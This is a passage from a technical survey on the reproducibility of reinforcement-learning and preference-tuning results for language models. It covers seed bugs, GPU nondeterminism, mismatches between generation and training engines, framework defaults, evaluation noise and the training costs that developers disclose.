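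Formulas in papers can be misread. In OpenAI's paper, the starting weights of the reward model's last layer are drawn from $\mathcal N(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the model's width, while OpenAI's code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two agree if the paper gives the variance and the code the standard deviation, though Huang and colleagues call the difference a typo. For a model of width 2,048, reading the paper's figure as a standard deviation would make the starting weights about 45 times too small.

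### Which additions keep PPO stable

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) tests which of the many recommended additions to PPO help when training a language model with a learned reward. It doesn't try to reproduce a single published result. Most of the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and Chinese dialogue.

With basic PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss stabilised, but people and GPT-4 didn't rate the responses as better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly. The problem was easier to see in other measurements. Responses became longer, the policy assigned higher probability to its own text, and its KL divergence from the starting model grew.

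Zheng and colleagues found that the KL penalty was critical for long runs, whereas Anthropic had reported that it made little difference. Both findings can be right, because Zheng and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, 50 times Anthropic's 0.001. They got similar results whether they started the critic from the reward model or from the fine-tuned model, which suggests that this choice matters less than Huang and colleagues' recommendation implies. But training the critic before updating the policy made the early updates steadier.

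Zheng and colleagues combined the most useful additions into a version of PPO they call PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Human judges preferred the English model trained with PPO-max to the supervised model on 62% of harmlessness prompts, and preferred the supervised model on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the split was 44% to 30%. These comparisons show that RLHF improved the model, but they don't include basic PPO, so the evidence for PPO-max over basic PPO comes mostly from training curves. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance.

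### DeepSeek's result and the plain GRPO baseline

DeepSeek reported 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, started from the same model and reached only 30% with plain GRPO. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's paper omitted important training details. They then added five changes, one after another:

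| Change | AIME 2024 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36% | Leaves responses that hit the length limit out of the loss |
| Higher clipping limit | 38% | Raises the upper limit on the importance ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41% | Subtracts up to 1 point as a response grows from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens |
| Token-level loss | 42% | Weights every token equally instead of every response |
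| Dynamic sampling | 50% | Replaces groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong |

The higher clipping limit lets the probability of rare tokens increase more. Under the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while clipping never limits increases for a token at 0.9. The token-level loss corrects the weighting in the original GRPO loss, which gives each token in a 100-token response 100 times the weight of each token in a 10,000-token response.

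The final version overtook DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but this doesn't show what DeepSeek did. Yu and colleagues trained on their own set of 17,000 problems, so their first run may differ from DeepSeek's in data as well as in settings. The 17-point gap shows how far short another team fell when working from the published description, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek's figure was wrong. Yu and colleagues also report only one score per configuration, with no spread across training runs, so the differences of 1 to 3 points between configurations are uncertain.

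"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" says its method can be readily transferred to other tasks but tests it only on mathematics. Dynamic sampling, which gave the largest single improvement, would probably help little with a learned reward model, because the responses in a group would rarely all receive the same score.

Two later papers compared new methods with both GRPO and DAPO on mathematics problems. In one comparison in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), GRPO averaged 88.8% and DAPO 87.8%. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) has two sets of results on AIME 2024. With one attempt per problem, GRPO scored 50.0% and DAPO 43.3% in the first set, and GRPO scored 56.7% and DAPO 63.3% in the second. Each gap is two questions out of 30. These results suggest that DAPO's 20-point gain over plain GRPO depends on the set-up, but they aren't failed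 replications, because the settings differ from those Yu and colleagues used.

### Re-evaluating released reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated released models again instead of retraining them. All the reinforcement-learning results they checked concern mathematics with verifiable rewards. They used the same evaluation software throughout and ran the smaller tests with ten seeds. The models in this table all started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and the margins are standard deviations across the ten evaluations:

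| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8% | 22.3 ± 5.2% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0% | 21.3 ± 4.2% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7% | 22.7 ± 5.6% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6% | 24.7 ± 6.5% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5% | 24.0 ± 6.4% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3% | 27.0 ± 3.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6% | 30.3 ± 4.3% |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They did reproduce DeepScaleR's improvement, with gains of about 8 points on both years of AIME.

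The results for STILL-3 are harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement, but STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, where the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is about 2.3 points. Random variation in the answers would not usually produce a gain that large. However, the gain amounts to only about two questions, and most of it disappeared on AIME 2025, which fits their suspicion of overfitting to AIME 2024.

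Reinforcement learning looked better when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 19.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that Open Reasoner Zero beat the instruction-tuned version on every benchmark, but in their table it scored lower on one of the six, Minerva, with 31.6% against 34.9%.

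They conclude that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces generalises better than reinforcement learning. The comparison is confounded because the models were trained on different data, and the supervised ones often learned from the outputs of much stronger models. Evaluating one released model ten times also doesn't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also checked the published claim that training for reasoning makes a model's answers less varied, which might improve its first attempt but worsen its results over several. They saw no consistent decline, but DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, so training mainly helped it find answers in fewer attempts that the starting model could also reach.

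### Understated baselines

A method can also appear to work because the model's score before training was underestimated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics. The best known, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points with random rewards and 28.8 points with correct ones. It put the starting model's score at about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Differences in the prompt, sampling temperature or method of extracting the answer can cause such a gap.

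If the trained model's score of about 70% is accurate, the gain from random rewards falls to 6 points. But a commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the LessWrong version of the analysis, pointed out that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain intact. An increase of the full 15 points seems unlikely, because it would put the model trained on correct rewards at about 93%, 10 points above Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, but measuring it requires testing both models in the same way. Chandak and colleagues couldn't do that because, as far as they knew, the trained weights weren't public. The commenter concluded that the papers offered too little evidence to be confident in their claims, which is fairer than concluding that the claims are false.

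The choice of algorithm may explain part of the effect. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues set up a toy problem with two equally good actions. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy already favoured. Random rewards could therefore strengthen a model's existing habits, raising its score if those habits suit mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* reported that rewards which worked for Qwen often failed for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method*, attribute such conflicting findings to how well the model and task are matched.

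*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives other reasons for caution. The trained model may get a larger budget than the baseline in evaluation, it may answer confidently where the baseline abstained, or the test questions may have been in its training data.

### Claims and results

| Claim | Original setting | What others repeated | Result | Likely reason for any gap |
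|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF summaries improve with model size (learned reward) | OpenAI's models, human judges | Huang and colleagues reimplemented it with Pythia models and GPT-3.5 as judge | Same pattern, but two of four 1B runs failed | Weak 1B reward model, untuned learning rate |
| The KL penalty has little effect (learned reward) | Anthropic, weight of 0.001 | Zheng and colleagues tested it on new models and data | Penalty critical for long runs | Changed setting, with a weight of 0.05 |
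| Reinforcement learning reaches 47% on AIME 2024 (verifiable reward) | DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-32B | Yu and colleagues reimplemented GRPO with their own data | 30%, then 50% after five changes | Undisclosed settings, possibly data |
| Open-RS gains 10–15% (verifiable reward) | R1-Distill 1.5B | Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the weights | 0.2–2.6 points on AIME 2024, not significant | Noise on small tests |
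| DeepScaleR improves reasoning (verifiable reward) | R1-Distill 1.5B | Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the weights | Confirmed, about 8 points on AIME | – |
| Open Reasoner Zero improves a base model (verifiable reward) | Qwen2.5-7B | Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the weights | Confirmed, 16 points on AIME 2024 | – |
| Random rewards add 21.4 points on MATH-500 (verifiable task) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting at about 49% | Chandak and colleagues compared the starting score with other published ones | Starting score nearer 64%, true gain unknown | Evaluation settings |

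Xiaoyi Li's comparison of DPO variants is the closest 2026 counterpart for preference losses, but it used a different task and settings, so SimPO's poor score there isn't a failed replication.

### What teams release

| Work | Listed releases | What a rerun would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisation work | Preference data, a 1.3B model, some code | Full PPO procedure |
| Huang and colleagues | Code, logs and 36 models, including 12 reward models | Little, since the data are public |
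| Zheng and colleagues | PPO code, Chinese and English reward models | Chinese preference data |
| Yu and colleagues | Training code and data | Little, though the paper doesn't list trained weights |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Evaluation code, prompts and model outputs | The evaluated models, from their developers |

In these cases, the lack of a complete recipe, meaning the code and every setting, most often blocks a training rerun. Without one, Huang and colleagues had to guess at OpenAI's procedure, and Yu and colleagues could not explain the gap between their results and DeepSeek's. For a re-evaluation, the trained weights matter most. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish the weights along with the model's answer to each test question, because the answers would let others check the scoring without running the model.

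To reproduce a result that used a learned reward, a second team needs the original reward model, or the preference data and the seed to train a similar one. Verifiable rewards are easier to reproduce because the team can rewrite an answer checker in an afternoon. In Huang and colleagues' runs, even reward models trained on the same data with different seeds produced noticeably different average scores.

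Complete code can also fail without an error message. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters using PPO and a learned reward, and released their checkpoints, preference data and scripts. Some versions of the standard libraries marked the LoRA adapters as frozen, so the run generated responses and computed a loss as usual but never changed the policy. Haque and colleagues fixed this by merging the fine-tuned adapter into the model and attaching a new one for PPO. Comparing the adapter's weights before and after the first few updates is enough to detect the problem.

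## Why identical settings can give different results

Rerunning released code with the published settings can produce a different score from the published one. A bug can stop the random seed from having any effect, and rounding on the GPU changes with batch size. Frameworks also apply default values for settings that papers leave out, and two evaluation scripts can score the same answers differently.

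### Seeds

In online training, the seed fixes the order of the prompts and the tokens the policy samples. An offline run samples no tokens and starts from pretrained weights, so with dropout off, the seed may affect only the order of the training examples.

Li's OXRL framework lost even that. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data and divides it among GPUs, has its own seed, set to 0 by default, and OXRL never passed it the seed of the run. Every "repeat" of an offline run therefore saw the same examples in the same order. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with three different seeds. After finding the bug, Li fixed it and retrained five methods:

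| Method | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 2.18 |

The average scores kept the same order, but the original DPO and SimPO scores were higher than any of the new ones. SimPO's original score was 4.8 points above its new average. KTO beat IPO with one seed and lost to it by 3 points with another.

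The standard deviations here use the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of runs. Li's figures for these five methods divide by the number of runs and are 18% smaller, while the figure for GRPO uses the sample formula. The choice of formula matters most with very few seeds. For DPO at 3 billion parameters, with two seeds, it changes the standard deviation from 2.0 points to 2.8.

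The bug is hard to reconcile with the accuracies reported in Li's sweep of 20 DPO variants. Li writes that 12 of them ended with byte-identical losses across all five seeds because of the sampler, but reports a spread in accuracy for every variant. Identical weights should give almost identical scores when tested by always taking the most likely token, yet even the 12 smallest spreads range from 0.60 to 2.41 points. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. Rounding during evaluation might account for some of it, or the losses and accuracies might come from different sets of runs.

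This affects how small a difference the sweep could detect. DPO's spread in the sweep was 2.27 points, three times its spread after the fix. To have an 80% chance of passing Li's significance test, a variant would need to beat DPO by almost 8 points with the larger spread, or about 2.6 points with the smaller one. Even 2.6 points is well above the 1 point Li claims.

A quick comparison of two runs with different seeds would have caught the bug, because the runs should load different first batches and end with different weights. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* and found that incorrect behaviour without a crash was among the most common symptoms. In one case, Colossal-AI's data loader kept serving the same prompts. In another, DeepSpeed gave different outputs for identical inputs despite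 a fixed seed.

### Rounding and batch size

GPUs store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that when a model generates text, the result for one prompt varies because the batch size changes, not because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions.

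To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

During training, the number of responses being generated falls as they finish, and the timing can vary between runs. A fixed seed gives the same random numbers, but a tiny change in probabilities can make the same number select a different token, and the rest of the response then diverges. Results can also vary because, in the backward pass, common versions of FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention, add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Even offline DPO can therefore vary slightly between runs.

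Batch-invariant kernels are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. This lightly optimised version took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses with an 8-billion-parameter model, about 60% longer than the 26 seconds standard vLLM took. That slowdown may be acceptable for debugging or a final evaluation, but it adds a lot of time to a long training run.

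### Different probabilities from the same weights

Online systems usually generate responses with one engine and train with another. In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM, which generated the responses, with FSDP, PyTorch's tool for training across GPUs. Given the same weights, the two could assign very different probabilities to the same token, in extreme cases 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

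Training is on-policy if the policy being updated is the one that wrote the responses. With two engines, this isn't quite true even when the weights are completely up to date. PPO's importance ratio can hide the problem, because frameworks often compute both of its probabilities with the training engine. On the first update the ratio is then exactly 1, however much the engines disagree. *QaRL* (2026) therefore separates PPO's ratio from a second one that measures only the mismatch:

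$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\theta_{\mathrm{old}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\theta_{\mathrm{old}})}.$$

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's update by $\min(w_t, C)$, where $C$ is a cap. If the generation engine gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.60, $w_t$ is 6, and a cap of 3 reduces that to 3. Masked importance sampling (MIS) would drop the token. If a token had a probability of 1 in vLLM but has a probability of 0 in FSDP, both methods give it a weight of zero. Without a correction, such a token would have an unusually large effect, because the policy gradient is strongest for tokens to which the training engine assigns low probabilities.

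A correction can also use one ratio for the whole response, the product of all the token ratios. This removes the bias that token-level weights leave, but the product becomes very noisy as responses get longer. If each token's log-probability is off by about 0.01 in a random direction, the ratio is typically off by a factor of 1.4 after 1,000 tokens and 2.7 after 10,000.

### Tests of the corrections

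*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by the group that later introduced DPPO, tries to remove the mismatch instead of correcting it. The paper attributes the mismatch to BF16, the 16-bit format that most training now uses. After 1, the next number BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. In FP16, an older format of the same size, it is about 1.0010, so rounding errors are one-eighth as large. But FP16 can't represent very large or very small numbers. Standard software handles the small ones by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

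To test both approaches, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved in 20–80% of attempts. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them in training. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat, another framework, before collapsing. Token-level TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but the runs still collapsed. MIS with one ratio per response was stable but slow, and reached 95%. With FP16 for both generation and training, accuracy reached 99%, even with a simple policy gradient. (The 11-point gap between frameworks for plain GRPO is a reminder that naming the algorithm and its settings doesn't fully specify a run.)

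FP16 also made the algorithms perform almost equally well. Some published differences between online algorithms may therefore reflect how sensitive each is to BF16's rounding errors. This test measured how well a model fitted its training problems, so the result calls for some caution. On AIME 2024, FP16 scored 39% and the best BF16 method 34%, a gap of one and a half questions.

FP16 was also more stable than BF16 in other set-ups. In BF16, a LoRA run collapsed after about 600 steps and a run with a model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150, while the FP16 versions of both stayed stable. Training in BF16 but generating in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, though it made generation nearly three times slower. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's limited range could cause problems in extremely large models.

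Thinking Machines solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels and a training engine that matched the generation engine bit for bit. In training on mathematics with verifiable rewards, the run without a correction collapsed, with a spike in the loss around step 318. Both exact matching and ordinary importance weighting prevented this. The result looks more favourable to simple corrections than Qi and colleagues' results, though the models, data and length of training all differed.

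Corrections take extra computation if the system needs another forward pass to get the training engine's original probabilities. Qi and colleagues put this at about 25% of training computation, while the earlier operation counts give a third.

Later work deals with mismatches that teams create deliberately by generating at 8-bit precision to save time. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that, with TIS, training with 8-bit generation matched the final performance of training with 16-bit generation. *AIS* (2026) also found that TIS made 8-bit generation more stable, but argues that the same correction strength doesn't suit every batch. *QaRL* instead makes the training engine's forward pass imitate the low-precision generator. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that asynchronous training can amplify the mismatch.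 verl corrects for stale weights and engine differences together by treating whatever generated the data as a separate policy.

The experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Thinking Machines used answer checks as rewards. The mismatch between the generation and training engines doesn't depend on the reward, so it should also occur with a learned reward, and it would affect the KL penalty too. Ordinary chat responses are shorter, which should make whole-response probability ratios less extreme, but these experiments don't show how often chat training would collapse. Offline DPO mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't use a generation engine during training. A team that stores the reference model's log-probabilities in advance should compute them with the training engine, or the policy and reference will appear to differ before training starts.

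### Framework defaults

A paper may say only that it used GRPO, and leave the framework to decide how to average the loss. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 400. The code can average over each response and then over the two responses, or it can average over all 500 tokens at once:

| Averaging | Weight of each token, short response | Weight of each token, long response | Total for short response | Total for long response |
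|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 50% | 50% |
| Per token | 0.002 | 0.002 | 20% | 80% |

If a bad response is four times as long as a good one, per-response averaging gives the encouragement and the discouragement equal weight, while per-token averaging gives the discouragement four times as much. But per-response averaging also shrinks the penalty on each token of a bad response as the response gets longer, which can encourage long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant instead, which keeps the 1:4 weighting but makes the whole update larger when responses are longer.

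The same option can even weight the two responses differently on different hardware. If memory is short, a framework may process the responses separately and add up the gradients. If it averages over tokens within each response and then averages the two results, each response gets half the weight, although the configuration specifies per-token averaging.

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traces such settings through the code of seven frameworks. TRL made per-token averaging its default in August 2025, so a GRPO script that relies on the default can train differently before and after that update. TRL also sets the KL coefficient to zero by default and turns on TIS when vLLM generates the responses. Zheng and colleagues' long runs depended heavily on the KL penalty, so a default of zero is risky with a learned reward.

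Option names can also cause mistakes. To stop GRPO from dividing by the standard deviation, verl users set `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false, while slime users set `disable_grpo_std_normalization` to true.

Two frameworks with the same KL coefficient can still apply different penalties. With $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence is $r-\log r-1$. Its average is correct, but differentiating it doesn't give the gradient of the KL divergence. For a sampled token, the two gradients are

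$$\underbrace{-\log r\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta}_{\text{KL divergence}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{(1-r)\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta}_{\text{differentiated estimate}}.$$

The two factors nearly agree when $r$ is close to 1. But if training has raised a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.50, $r$ is 0.1 and the factors are 2.3 and 0.9, so the penalty pulls the probability back with only 40% of the intended force. The penalty matters most in this case, since the policy may have learned a phrase that the reward model scores too highly. If the probability has instead fallen from 0.50 to 0.05, the pull is about four times as strong as intended.

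A NeMo-RL developer added a corrected KL gradient as an option in June 2025, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the corrected gradient standard for every NeMo-RL run with a KL penalty. The earlier experiments suggest the change may have little effect in many runs, but the same KL coefficient no longer produces quite the same gradient in old and new versions.

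Published advice doesn't settle which defaults are best. For example, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and Xu and colleagues' version of PPO each handle advantage normalisation differently, and their choices are based on different models, data and code. Pan cites Liu and colleagues' *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) as a controlled study that compares such techniques within one implementation. Using a single implementation removes differences between frameworks, but a technique's benefit may still depend on the model and the reward.

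### Evaluation

Even a single trained model can get different scores on mathematics, partly because programs differ in how they find the final answer in a response. In Li's original runs at 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat DPO by 3.5 points under strict scoring and by 5.8 under flexible scoring. Flexible scoring can also lower a score, as it did by 4.9 points for SimPO at 7 billion parameters. It often takes the last number in a response, so text after the correct answer can make it pick the wrong number.

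Small tests add noise. Qi and colleagues ran one model, with no further training, in three number formats and sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 question:

| Format | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 22.6% | 29.9% |
| FP16 | 20.1% | 30.9% |
| FP32 | 22.3% | 28.4% |

FP16 came last with the shorter limit and first with the longer one, so the differences of up to 2.5 points are probably noise. Each score averages 32 attempts per question, but there are only 30 questions, so 2.5 points is less than one question.

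Preference test results also depend on the judge. Random mistakes by the judge pull win rates towards 50%, so a model that truly wins 70% of comparisons scores 58% with a judge that is right 70% of the time. A weaker model that truly wins 60% gets the same score with a judge that is right 90% of the time. Win rates from papers with different judges therefore aren't comparable, even if both use the same prompts and opponent. A judge can also make much worse mistakes, and one of Oh and colleagues' reward models favoured empty responses.

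Human ratings are a useful check on a model judge. Changing the judge made little difference in Xu and colleagues' dialogue comparison, where GPT-4 and people preferred PPO to DPO by similar margins.

Length bias persists however many prompts are used. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. If one model's response is longer on 80% of prompts, its expected win rate is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$. With 500 prompts the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the judge's bias could be mistaken for a statistically significant improvement. Length differences can be large in practice, as they were between PPO and DPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama experiments. Length-controlled win rates adjust for this statistically. A simpler check is to compare only responses of similar length, as Huang and colleagues did for their summaries.

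### What a paper should report

For others to check a result, a paper needs to give at least the following:

- **Every seed's score.** The number of training runs and the formula for any spread should appear beside the scores, along with confirmation that changing the seed changed the data order.
- **The full configuration after the framework has filled in its defaults.** This includes the loss averaging, advantage normalisation, KL coefficient and estimator, and the size of the batches that each GPU processes at once. The exact code version is needed too, because defaults change.
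- **Both engines and their number formats.** An online run should also report any mismatch correction and its cap. Swift's *training inference mismatch* guide describes an option that logs measures of the mismatch, including the effective sample size, without changing the training. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before runs collapsed, so a plot of it over time would help explain a failed repeat.
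- **The source of the reward.** A paper should come with its reward model or its answer-checking code.
- **The evaluation procedure and the responses.** A mathematics result needs the prompt, sampling settings, answer-extraction rule and number of attempts per question. A preference result needs the judge's exact version and instructions, the number of prompts and the average response lengths. The starting model should go through the same procedure, and every response should be public, as Chandak and colleagues recommend.

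## What developers disclose about large training runs

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers' technical reports cover models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and show which methods teams chose when each run was expensive. They seldom show how well another method would have worked, because few teams can afford to train such a large model twice.

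### Several methods in sequence

Many teams use both DPO and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI tuned its OLMo 2 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute used PPO for the last stage at first, then switched to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model and no longer needed a reward model. Since a program already supplied the rewards, the reward model probably served to initialise PPO's critic.

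The institute kept this order for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report that the last stage, reinforcement learning, raised scores over the DPO models by 8–13 points for instruction following and 5–6 points for complex reasoning. But for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this stage took 145 times as many GPU-hours as DPO, and the comparison doesn't show what DPO could have achieved with more data and compute.

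Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes nearly the reverse order, with verifiable rewards first and RLHF last. Between them, Nvidia ran a separate stage for software engineering, because those responses are slow to generate and would have delayed training on other tasks. It added RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the overall quality of interactions. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), Nvidia ran RLHF before using GRPO on agent tasks. Training on simulated tool use raised that model's score on 500 public tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, from 48 to 56. This result supports adding the stage, but it is not evidence that GRPO works better than PPO or that one order works better than another.

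*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a change of approach in which DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It used rules or test cases to score tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model with a generative one, in which the policy itself evaluates responses against a rubric and is also trained to judge better. DeepSeek says this works well with very few human annotations. Because the policy and its judge share weights, they may also share blind spots.

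DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation to train a single final model from more than ten specialist models. The final model writes a response and is trained to match a specialist's probabilities at every token, so it gets much more detailed feedback than one score per response. DeepSeek says this avoids the performance loss that often comes from merging weights or training on all the tasks together.

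DeepSeek distils its specialist models by comparing their probabilities with the trained model's for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing only the token the model sampled would take fewer resources, but DeepSeek found that the noise in this estimate often made training unstable. For example, if the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.31, but the estimate from one sampled token is either $-0.41$ or $+1.39$. To save memory, DeepSeek stores the specialists' last-layer hidden states and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

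In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia also finishes with distillation from several teachers, following the method it used in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) uses distillation alongside separate kinds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, general tasks and agents.

| Report | Main tuning stages | Training signal after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | Fine-tuning, DPO, PPO or GRPO | Preference pairs, then verifiable rewards |
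| *Olmo 3*, Think models | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Preference pairs, then verifiable rewards |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Fine-tuning, two stages of reinforcement learning, RLHF | Verifiable rewards first, human preferences last |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | RLHF, GRPO | Generative reward model, then agent tasks |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Fine-tuning, asynchronous GRPO, teacher training, distillation | Verifiable rewards, then teachers' probabilities |
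| *DeepSeek-V4* | Fine-tuning and GRPO for each specialist, distillation | Programs or a generative reward model, then specialists' probabilities |

The terms in such reports can be imprecise. Nvidia describes the GRPO stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra as using verifiable rewards, but the stage covers chat and safety, which a program can't fully check, so a model probably judged some of the responses. Nvidia also gives a batch size of 8,192 with 16 rollouts per sample, which could mean 8,192 responses or 131,072. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It covers a model trained on B200 and H100 GPUs with a GRPO variant called GSPO.

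A few teams mention alternatives they rejected. Pan notes that the developers of MiniMax-M1, a 456-billion-parameter model, tried DAPO's higher clipping limit but dropped it, and introduced their own loss, CISPO. The developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, kept the objective from their earlier k1.5 model.

### Disclosed GPU-hours and costs

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Morrison and colleagues give a full breakdown by stage for Olmo 3. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *EngGPT2* (2026) also give figures, each for a smaller project.

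| Model | GPU-hours | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 (H800) | Reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 661 (H100) | Final DPO run |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 95,900 (H100) | Final reinforcement-learning run |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 5,706 (H100) | Final reinforcement-learning run |
| CantoneseLLM v2, two sizes | 1,697 | Reinforcement learning, without failed attempts |
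| Indic reasoning model | 763 (H200) | The 40 steps of reinforcement learning behind the released model |
| EngGPT2 | About 4,000 | All tuning after pre-training |

At $2 per H100-hour, the price the Olmo team uses, DPO for the 32-billion-parameter Think model cost about $1,300 and reinforcement learning about $192,000. Most of the difference comes from generating long responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generation accounted for 87% of the energy used in the two stages. Even with asynchronous training, the GPUs that updated the policy spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses.

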